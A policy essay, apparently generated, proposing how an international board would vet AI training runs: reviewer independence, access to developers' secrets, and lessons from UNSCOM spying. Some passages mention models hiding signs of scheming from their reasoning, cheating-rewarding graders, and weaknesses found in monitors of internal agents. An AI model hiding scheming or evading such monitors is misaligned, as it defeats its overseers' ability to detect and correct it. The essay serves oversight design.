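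The ban on secondment should apply to every voting member. The 15-seat plan let experts keep their jobs in government laboratories because the pool of experts is so small. If the board employs them full time, they can resign from those jobs first, but some will refuse. Suppose just over half of the 24 eligible reviewers left on the invented roster worked for governments, the same share as on the methyl bromide committee in 2004. If none of them would resign, only about 11 reviewers would remain. Specialists who advise on single cases without voting could therefore keep their government jobs, provided that the board publishes who employs them.

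The rules on removing members need the most careful drafting. States should be able to bring a charge of serious misconduct or incapacity, but a small independent tribunal should decide it after hearing the member. The treaty could provide for a tribunal of three judges, drawn by lot from a standing list with no more than one judge per country. The member would stay in office until the tribunal ruled, which would protect guilty members as well. If a case took six months, the board would handle about 12 dossiers in that time, and a member who had taken a bribe might vote on all of them. The tribunal could suspend a member from particular dossiers before ruling, but only on strong evidence, because a government could otherwise use a baseless charge to keep a critic away from the medical dossier.

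If the founders insist that states must decide on removal, abstentions should count as votes against it. Bustani's opponents won 48 of the 98 votes and abstentions, so under that rule they would not have had even a simple majority.

### Unattributed votes and residence abroad

If nobody can find out how a member voted, a government can't reliably punish or reward the vote. A member under pressure could promise to vote yes and then vote no. Similarly, governments can reappoint judges on the EU's Court of Justice every six years, but the court publishes neither votes nor dissents.

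An exemption board would have to do more than leave out names. A published vote of 11 to 0 shows how everyone voted, so the board should announce only whether a finding got the eight votes it needed. State delegates would have to leave before members discussed their views. Reasons and dissents should be unsigned, although readers would suspect that a long dissent about deception in the medical model came from C or K, the two members who cover alignment. The chair could reduce that risk by having one person edit all the texts.

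The main drawback of a secret ballot is that it makes members less accountable. Researchers could compare FDA advisers' votes with their financial ties only because the votes were public. With a secret ballot, outsiders could not tell whether members with research money from developers favoured those developers, and a member could vote carelessly without damaging her reputation. A partial remedy is to seal the votes for ten years and then release them, or to let an independent statistician study them sooner and publish only totals. Members might worry about the later release, but a government would have to wait ten years to learn how they voted and retaliate. On balance, secrecy seems worth the loss of accountability, as long as the board still publishes its reasoning in full.

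Some members will need somewhere to live outside their own country. When the three Chinese reporters lost their jobs, they also lost their permission to live in the United States, although they had said that they feared going home. The board's agreement with its host country should give members and their immediate families the right to live there during the member's term and for several years afterwards. Neither the United States nor China should be the host, because the host could use residence permits to pressure members.

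Relocation is expensive and hard on families, and it doesn't protect parents or siblings who stay behind. If a member moves abroad, her home government may also call her a defector to discredit her findings. The board should offer residence to all members on the same terms, so that accepting it doesn't mark anyone as disloyal.

### Would states accept a board they cannot influence?

Governments may answer that they have no reason to trust unelected people whom they can neither instruct nor dismiss, and who could make serious mistakes about national security. The OPCW made a related argument in Bustani's case, claiming that the loss of confidence in him endangered the organisation. The tribunal rejected that as a reason for dismissing him without a fair hearing. An organisation can still be in real danger if a state that pays much of its budget threatens to leave, and the other states may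 then decide that its survival matters more than one official's rights.

The two-layer design partly answers this objection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States or China could still veto a run that the experts had cleared, so neither needs to control members to stop a rival's project. They would, however, lose the power to get their own applicants cleared. States could also exert influence openly by questioning candidates before appointment, challenging a finding in writing and receiving an audit of the board's spending, which would leave a record that others can examine.

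Each government also gains from rules that limit its own power over members. The United States would give up its hold over two American members in exchange for China giving up its hold over two Chinese ones. This bargain appeals to Washington only if it believes the protection works in China, and an oath is unlikely to convince it. Washington would probably assume that a member with relatives in China could still be pressured, and Beijing might think the same about an American whose career depends on a security clearance.

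When an application comes from the United States or China, that country's nationals on the board should answer questions but not vote. If the medical applicant were Chinese, nine members would vote and six would have to agree, which keeps the two-thirds rule. Even if Washington could make both Americans vote no, the other seven could still clear the run. However, the board would lose two expert votes on the applications it is likely to see most often. The appointments committee would have to make sure that the remaining voters could still judge every critical field in the matrix without the two American members or without the two Chinese members.

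## Giving reviewers access to proprietary training plans

Board members depend on the applicant for their evidence, even if no government can pressure them. A developer's training plan is one of its most valuable secrets, and parts of it could help criminals as well as competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies in 2026, and the companies' terms suggest where a board and an applicant would disagree.

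### What reviewers would need to see

Reviewers would need seven things to judge the invented medical application. The table ranks them from 1 (highest) to 7 (lowest) by how much they would help the review and by how much harm a leak could do. The ranks are rough judgements, and a different application could change them.

| Item | Use to reviewers | Harm if leaked | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot models and checkpoints | 1 | 1 | Reviewers can test them directly, but a thief could train a stolen copy further |
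| RL environments and graders | 2 | 5 | They determine which behaviour the training rewards |
| Security plan | 3 | 2 | It covers escape and theft, so a thief could use it as a guide |
| Training data | 4 | 3 | It may include patient records and the genetic sequences of pathogens |
| Staff | 5 | 6 | They know things that nobody wrote down |
| Training code | 6 | 4 | It contains the applicant's methods, but few dangers are visible in code alone |
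| Compute schedule and chip logs | 7 | 7 | They settle the FLOP total and little else |

Copies of the model come first in both rankings, but reviewers can test a copy without possessing it, by sending questions to a computer that the applicant controls. Before the run, they would test the 5-billion-parameter pilot, which would also be much less harmful to lose than the full model.

Reviewers need copies of the model from several stages of training, because the finished model may not show what happened earlier. Charnock and colleagues cite measurements from the RL training of OpenAI's o3 model, during which the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent. They warn that signs of scheming can also appear during training and then vanish if the model learns to leave them out of its written reasoning.

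The RL environments are very useful to reviewers and less dangerous to share. Such material is sensitive mainly in bulk, according to work by Apollo Research that Charnock and colleagues cite, and reviewers don't need all of it, so a developer can show them a sample at fairly low risk. Suppose the medical applicant has 2,000 environments, and 40 of them have graders that reward cheating. A random sample of 100 would miss all 40 about 13 percent of the time, and a sample of 200 just over 1 percent of the time. The reviewers must draw the sample themselves, because the applicant could pick only good environments.

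Developers might object to ranking the compute schedule low. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of facts too commercially sensitive to publish. A competitor could use the schedule to estimate when the medical model will be ready. The board could keep the schedule confidential and publish only whether the chip logs matched the declared total.

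### Four forms of access

The easiest form of access to provide is a written summary by the applicant, but a board that had only the summary would not know what else to ask for. Even a full internal report has limits as evidence. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, another Anthropic report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how the company used its own models. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

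In a supervised reading room, reviewers see the original documents but can't take them away. American patent lawsuits offer a model. Charnock and colleagues describe how experts read the other side's source code on secured computers at its lawyers' offices, where staff log every inspection and no copies may leave. This would work for the medical applicant's code, security plan and safety case, but badly for the 5 trillion tokens of training data, which would take one person more than 28,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Reviewers would have to search and sample the data with software that the applicant did not write.

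Most outside evaluations of frontier models have been done remotely, with reviewers sending questions to a model over the internet and reading its answers. Remote testing shows what a pilot can do, but the applicant could connect the reviewers to a safer model than the one it plans to scale up. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count this among the main difficulties when one country tests another's AI. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that could run only code both sides have approved, might prevent this without revealing either side's secrets to the other. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state.

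In an embedded assessment, reviewers work on the applicant's premises, use its systems and talk to its staff. They can compare the documents with what engineers do, and follow up on anything unexpected the same day. They also learn much more than they would through the other forms of access, including things they overhear.

| Form of access | Is the run safe? | Is it needed? | Can anyone check the conditions? |
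|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary | Only the applicant's claims | Mostly | No |
| Supervised reading room | Partly, from code, data samples and the safety case | Mostly | Partly, because practice may differ from the plan |
| Remote testing | Partly, from the pilot's abilities | Yes, if reviewers can also test a lawful alternative | No |
| Embedded assessment | As well as anyone can tell before the run | Yes | Mostly, from the working systems |

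Brundage and colleagues make a similar point with a scale of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and they can rule out significant deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A board has to assume that some applicants will cheat, so it wants more assurance than current methods offer. Scher and Thiergart argue that, for treaties, physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, which is a good reason for a board to insist on visits.

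Not every reviewer has to work on site. For the medical case, the doctors and the health economist could work mostly from written results, and the virologist could test the pilot remotely. An RL engineer, an alignment tester and a security engineer could spend three weeks on site and return when the run reaches each checkpoint. Their first stay would take 45 working days between them, half of the 90 available for a whole dossier in the hypothetical workload, so either the total would have to increase or other fields would get less time.

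### What evaluators saw at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call it the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it. The exercise covered only part of the monitoring, and the two organisations had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

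The other assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave three researchers two days on site. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site, or at most 18 person-days. Charnock and colleagues note that the researchers could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

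Three people could not read all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". His experience supports the earlier caution about letting AI tools decide which parts of a dossier people read. Broad access is of little use to a team that only has time to read a small fraction of the material.

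A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. METR published the results in October and reported several new weaknesses there too.

These exercises suggest that even one or two outsiders can find real flaws in a developer's safeguards within weeks. They offer less evidence about forecasting, because none involved reviewing a plan for a training run that had not begun. The developers also agreed to each one voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may be more willing to invite evaluators when it expects good results, though OpenAI had little reason to expect them after the break-in.

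The late transcripts at OpenAI are the most useful lesson for a board. If a review has a fixed end date, an applicant gains by delivering the important files in the last week. The board should start the review period only when the reviewers, not the applicant, say that the material is complete.

### Controls that protect secrets and can weaken a review

Developers have good reasons to control what reviewers do with their secrets. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for models that were already public, and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes its precautions as of February, which include security tests and audits at least once a year and automatic escalation of any alert unresolved for 12 hours. Even with these precautions, a small nonprofit holding six developers' secrets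 would be an attractive target, and an exemption board would be even more attractive.

Every common control also gives the applicant a way to make the review less effective.

| Control | What it prevents | How an applicant could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Company-managed devices | Files leaving on a reviewer's laptop | Blocking the reviewers' own test software, or reading their draft findings |
| Logging | Undetected snooping | Seeing which weakness the reviewers are pursuing and fixing or hiding it first |
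| Limits on copies | Bulk theft | Leaving the reviewers with no evidence if the applicant later disputes a finding |
| Vetting | Spies and competitors on the team | Rejecting the most demanding reviewers |
| Confidentiality agreements | Disclosure to rivals | Stopping reviewers from reporting a danger |
| Redaction | Secrets in a published report | Removing unfavourable evidence |

The board can reduce the first two problems by splitting custody of the computers and logs. Reviewers would use the applicant's computers to look at its systems, but write their notes on a board machine that never connects to the applicant's network and stays in a locked room on site. A third party would hold the logs and open them only if someone suspected a leak. The applicant would lose some ability to spot a dishonest reviewer in real time, so the third party should run automatic checks for bulk copying.

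The board could keep evidence in escrow. Reviewers would seal the files supporting each important finding in encrypted storage that opens only with two keys, one held by the applicant and one by the board. An applicant that disputed a finding would have to supply its key or accept the reviewers' account.

Vetting needs more care because the applicant has a legitimate interest in who reviews its plans. Countries already approve international nuclear inspectors individually, partly to protect industrial secrets. Mother Jones reports that many of OpenAI's new agreements let it approve each member of the research team. An exemption board should let the applicant object to a named reviewer for a stated reason, such as a recent job with a rival, but the board should decide whether to uphold the objection. Otherwise the applicant would be choosing its own reviewers, which the rules on conflicts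 of interest are meant to prevent.

Access to staff is especially easy to restrict. Apollo's evaluators at OpenAI may talk freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with doubts about the medical run would be unlikely to raise them on those terms. Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed having their employees watch embedded teams at work, which could also discourage candour. The board should have the right to privately interview anyone who works on the run.

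Confidentiality agreements also have a weakness for developers, because a court may override them. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Developers may therefore fear that anything an evaluator writes down will end up in a lawsuit. A treaty body could protect them better than a private evaluator can, because the 1946 convention on UN immunities prevents authorities from searching the papers of experts on mission. That protection should cover the applicant's secrets, but the board must remain free to publish its findings and warn governments of imminent danger.

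Developers also tend to overlook how much they already trust their own staff. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators bound by strict rules, including a cooling-off period, may in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be able to move directly to a competitor.

### What may the reviewers publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them editorial independence a few days later. Citing two people familiar with the talks, Reuters reports that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October.

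Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve the full text. But Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

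A company's right to block conclusions can influence a report even if the company doesn't use it. METR said that, for an earlier evaluation of an OpenAI model, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for secrets, and that METR had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. For that reason, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

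The Hugging Face investigation is a more troubling example. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though both said the report lost no other material that mattered to their conclusions. They defended the findings and spoke well of the access they eventually got. But they also acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted and redacted the report. They knew that future access depended on goodwill, so nobody had to threaten them.

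An exemption board would be in a stronger position, since applicants need its approval. It should still allow redactions, but only from a short list, such as code, patient data and details that would help an attacker. The board would decide disputed cases, mark each redaction in its report and state whether it affected the conclusion. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar notes for embedded assessments. If the board removed a pathogen test from its published report on the medical model, for example, readers would still learn that the test existed and whether the model had passed.

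The political body that decides on the exemption may need more detail than the public gets. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while outsiders receive a summary. An international board would similarly give a confidential report to the council of states, but some of those states might want to steal the contents. The council should therefore receive the findings and the reasons for them, but no code, parameters or raw data. This also avoids the choice the ozone panel proposed in 2004 between disclosure and an incomplete report.

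### How far the companies have kept their promises

Amodei promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access soon afterwards. By late November 2026, Anthropic had come closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise.

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the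 company also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and Accenture was still negotiating its access in the autumn. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025.

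Even METR does not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. An exemption board could usually accept the first two restrictions, but its reviewers would need to know the architecture to work out how many parameters count towards a run's FLOP. If the medical applicant kept its architecture secret, reviewers could not check whether the run would stay below 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

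OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on the assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for disputes, cooling-off periods and publication.

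| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Pre-approved staff, and OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest RL run so far | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
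| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz, who is the source for the length and some of the limits, welcomes the work but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

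OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The assessors may also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm anything they learn in informal conversations. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

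That last rule is better than a simple ban, but a board should reverse it and count anything a reviewer learns from staff as evidence unless the applicant can rebut it. If an engineer said that the medical model's sandbox failed a test last month, reviewers under OpenAI's rule could report the failure only if the company confirmed it or they found their own proof. An exemption board could ask for the test records and treat the question as open until it saw them.

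Pilot schemes can reasonably start small, and OpenAI had no legal duty to admit anyone. The narrow scope matters more if a company presents the result as assurance of its overall safety. For example, an applicant might submit a favourable Transluce report on its alignment tests as evidence that a new training run was safe. The board should check what the evaluators were allowed to see before giving such a report any weight.

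### When an applicant refuses access

Kalkar and colleagues observe that independent evaluation in 2026 relies on the goodwill of a few companies. If a developer refuses to show an evaluator something, the evaluator can complain in public or leave, but neither stops the developer from training its next model.

The earlier MIRI draft would change this for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. States would have to submit all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give the agency's staff supervised access to all the data, with logging and protection against copying. The agency could deny a run if its access to the data was insufficient. The draft doesn't state the same rule for exemptions above 10^24 FLOP, but requiring less disclosure for larger runs would make little sense.

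The agency could also choose to overlook a refusal, because the draft leaves denial to its discretion. This could avoid rejecting a whole application over one missing document, but a powerful state could press the agency to be lenient. A stricter rule would tie the consequence to the matrix of fields. If reviewers could not answer a critical question without the missing item, they would have to give a verdict of "unable to assess", without accusing anyone of hiding anything.

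Applicants sometimes have good reasons to refuse a request. A hospital that supplied patient records for the medical run might be legally unable to let foreign reviewers read them. The applicant could offer to run the reviewers' search software over the records and return only totals, such as how many files contain genetic sequences. The board should accept a substitute that answers the same question and is equally hard to fake. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend that developers grant every request for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they share that reason with the evaluators.

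If an applicant falsifies or conceals evidence, the board should refuse the application and bar the applicant from reapplying for a fixed period, perhaps two years. If the applicant had swapped the pilot for a safer model, for example, the board could no longer trust the rest of the dossier. If an applicant withdraws access after training has started, the run should stop immediately until the reviewers have access again, because waiting for the next checkpoint could allow more than three weeks of unobserved training.

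One objection to strict rules is that developers may avoid review, which is a serious concern when assessments are voluntary. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company risks embarrassment and lawsuits by inviting evaluators but not by keeping them out, so harsh terms could leave only the least cooperative developers unexamined. The objection is much weaker under a moratorium, because a developer that avoids review gets no exemption. It can still train the 33-billion-parameter model, which the cap is meant to allow.

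A developer could also move to a country outside the agreement, which would be easier for a smaller run. Scher and Thiergart consider AI chips fairly easy to track because few companies make them, and note that export controls reduce the number of governments whose cooperation is essential. A run that needed 100,000 chips would be hard to relocate unnoticed. The medical run needs only a thousand, fewer than the roughly 5,000 at the sites that Scher and Thiergart worry could train a model together. The threat to move is therefore most credible for runs just above the cap, which are also the most likely to be harmless.

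The medical applicant would gain little by leaving if member states barred their hospitals from using models trained in breach of the agreement. A developer that wanted a model for its own research, or for a government outside the agreement, would not mind losing those customers. Such a developer could move abroad even if the board asked only for a written summary, so lenient access rules would not solve the problem. The remedy is to control the chips and bring more states into the agreement.

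Strict access rules will lead some honest applicants to give up an exemption to protect their methods, and patients whom their models might have helped will go without that help. In the screening example, that could mean 200 missed cases in every million people tested. The board can reduce this loss by publishing its access terms in advance and requesting only the information it needs to answer its questions, but it shouldn't try to eliminate the loss by approving runs that its reviewers were unable to examine.

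## Preventing states from using the board for espionage

Reviewers who can enter a developer's offices and read its training plans would interest any foreign intelligence service. Arms inspectors have had this problem for decades. In the best-documented case, American intelligence reportedly hid listening equipment in the monitoring system of the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s.

### How UNSCOM came to depend on governments

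After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with the nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation of the 2003 war, that the work was supposed to be quick because sanctions would make Iraq declare everything. Iraq instead denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995.

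UNSCOM needed governments' help to find what Iraq was hiding. According to a later plan for its successor (United Nations (2000)), governments lent the commission most of its staff and kept paying their salaries. The United States and France supplied overhead images. Inspection teams, some of nearly 100 people, held briefings and debriefings at an American base in Bahrain. Blix thought holding debriefings there was a bad idea, and the IAEA did not use the base.

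Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, told the Washington Post reporter Gellman (1999) that in 1991, early in UNSCOM's work, American team leaders had reported their findings directly to Washington. Ekeus said he objected strongly and stopped the practice.

### Two eavesdropping operations in Iraq

In January 1999 two American newspapers reported that the United States had spied on Iraq through UNSCOM. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) described an operation, code-named Shake the Tree, to listen to the elite units that protected Saddam Hussein. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation, which used commercial scanners to pick up the radios of Iraqis who were hiding weapons from inspectors. Because these Iraqis belonged to Saddam's inner circle, Washington also learned about his security.

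American officials soon admitted that they had received such intelligence. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that the officials called it a byproduct of the inspections and denied any joint effort to overthrow Saddam.

Two months later Gellman described a second operation, which UNSCOM had not authorised. The commission had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and its inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays carried the pictures to Baghdad. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in them that could intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Such messages are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites because they travel in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop. The messages had little to do with banned weapons,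 and one inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation so that headquarters would not interfere, but did not tell Ekeus or his Australian successor, Richard Butler. The commission's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the chief engineer of the relays, who disclosed very little about the work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. US officials had considered the risk that the operation would discredit arms inspections, but thought it was unlikely to be discovered. Yet an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that they came from an American operation. Britain intercepted his message and asked Washington about it in May 1997, almost two years before newspapers reported the story.

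The evidence for the second operation is good but not conclusive. It comes from unnamed government employees and classified documents, and the United States government has apparently never confirmed the operation. In January 1999 an official said that everyone the United States placed in UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM. By March several spokesmen would no longer repeat that, although *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States did was to support the commission. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians constantly took the relays apart and should have found the antennas. Butler reportedly told associates that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if the story was true, though he had publicly denied that his staff were spies.

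Later accounts support the general charge. Açık Radyo's *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002) describes a Swedish radio interview in which Ekeus accused the United States and other countries of manipulating inspections for their own ends. He said the Americans wanted to know how Iraq's security services were organised and where Saddam was. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that intelligence officers had certainly served on UNSCOM's teams, though he did not know how often.

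The inspections had already stopped when the press reports appeared. UNSCOM had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq had not let it back. The reports made its return much less likely, because Iraq had been accusing it of espionage for years and could now quote American newspapers. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" the commission's credibility. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* quotes later evidence from Ekeus, who complained that the Council had dissolved what was arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament.

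### What UNMOVIC changed

The new body was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), chaired by Blix. The Council created it by 11 votes to none, with four abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999).

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly lent by governments | Mostly UN employees |
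| Who paid them | Mostly their governments | The UN, from Iraqi oil revenue |
| Intelligence | Went in and out | In only, through one office |
| Transit base | American base in Bahrain | Cyprus |

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284* (1999) made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants, subject to the UN Charter's ban on instructions from governments. It also called for recruitment from as many countries as possible and made Iraq liable for the costs. Under the organisational plan that Blix submitted in April 2000, governments could send intelligence only to him or to a single office, where an official assessed it critically and passed sensitive items on only to Blix and people he named. UNMOVIC could ask governments to clarify a tip and tell them what kind of information it needed. In the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating Inspections*, Blix said he did not want any intelligence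 data until he had hired an expert to handle it.

It is hard to tell how well the new rules worked, because UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the invasion of March 2003. No comparable misuse of its inspectors seems to have come to light. Early in 2003 Blix reported about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites, with access to all of them and only one delay, according to the Iraq Inquiry. But he thought Iraq had let the inspectors in mainly because of the American military build-up, so the staffing rules can't have contributed much to that access.

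Blix also applied the one-way rule loosely. He told the inquiry that UNMOVIC probably did let intelligence services know whether their tips had led to anything, although a strict reading would have made them wait for his report to the Security Council. He considered this reasonable, but Iraq might have disagreed, because it feared that inspectors would pass on the positions of its conventional weapons as targets (Powell, 2004, *Seeking the Truth*).

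The reforms led to a loss of experienced staff. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those on government contracts had to apply for the new posts in open competition.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran and the IAEA accuse each other of spying, and their dispute shows how little an agency can do about such accusations when nobody can check them. In June 2025 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed confidential IAEA documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). He had already reported this to member states, but confidentially.

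The same month, Iran claimed that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA working with Israel. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, citing an Iranian intelligence source, adds that the agency gave Israel confidential Iranian letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. In July, an Iranian MP alleged that inspectors had hidden microchips in their shoes (Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025)). No independent source appears to have confirmed any of these claims.

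A later Iranian claim weakens the earlier ones. In September 2025 Iran's intelligence ministry showed private photographs of Grossi and his family, which it said came from Israeli intelligence sources, as proof that Israel spied on him too (Iran International). If that is true, Israel could have stolen Iran's letters from the IAEA without help from the agency's staff.

The consequences are better established than the accusations. After the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law that requires its Supreme National Security Council to approve every inspection (The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025)). Iran has since allowed almost no inspections. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Two days later Iran's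 foreign ministry accused Grossi of helping to justify war (Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026)). In November Iran again rejected unlimited inspections, and its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the disruption was blaming the victim (Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

Iran says it shut the inspectors out mainly because of the attacks, so it might have done so even without any suspicion of espionage. But an exemption board should expect similar accusations and prepare for them. It could keep a register of every contact with an intelligence service and let an outside auditor inspect it. An applicant that accused the board of passing its secrets to a rival could then at least get an answer from the auditor instead of the board.

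### The Russian operation in The Hague

A state may also attack the reviewing body to steal information it holds. On 10 April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* describes how they parked a rented car beside the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, with an antenna under a jacket in the boot. Their equipment could break into the building's wifi and capture staff login details. Dutch intelligence stopped them on the afternoon of 13 April and put them on a plane the same day.

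DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reports that the OPCW was investigating the poisoning of former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and that the Dutch said the GRU team had not breached the OPCW's systems. Russia dismissed the accusation as fantasy (DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018)). The Dutch account is much better supported than the claims about the IAEA, because the Dutch published photographs, receipts and details of the equipment they seized.

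The team also had train tickets to Switzerland, and one laptop contained searches about a laboratory in Spiez that tests samples for the OPCW. An exemption board that sent parts of a dossier to outside evaluators would have the same weak point. It should hold those evaluators to its own security rules and give them only what each test requires.

### What a rival could learn from a dossier

Suppose the invented medical applicant gives the board a full dossier, and a spy on the staff passes it to a rival state.

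| Contents | What the rival could do | Whether the applicant could repair the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Train better models with the same chips | No |
| Data sources | Get the same data, or plant false records in it | Partly, by changing suppliers |
| Chip locations | Watch, sabotage or bomb the site | Slowly, by moving the chips |
| Security weaknesses | Steal the model's parameters | Yes, if it learns of the leak in time |

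Methods are the most valuable thing for a rival to steal over the long term, because they can improve every model it trains afterwards. Neither methods nor parameters can be recalled once stolen, but parameters belong to a single model, which newer models will overtake. Once the rival's engineers understand a method, they no longer need the stolen file and can claim to have invented the method themselves.

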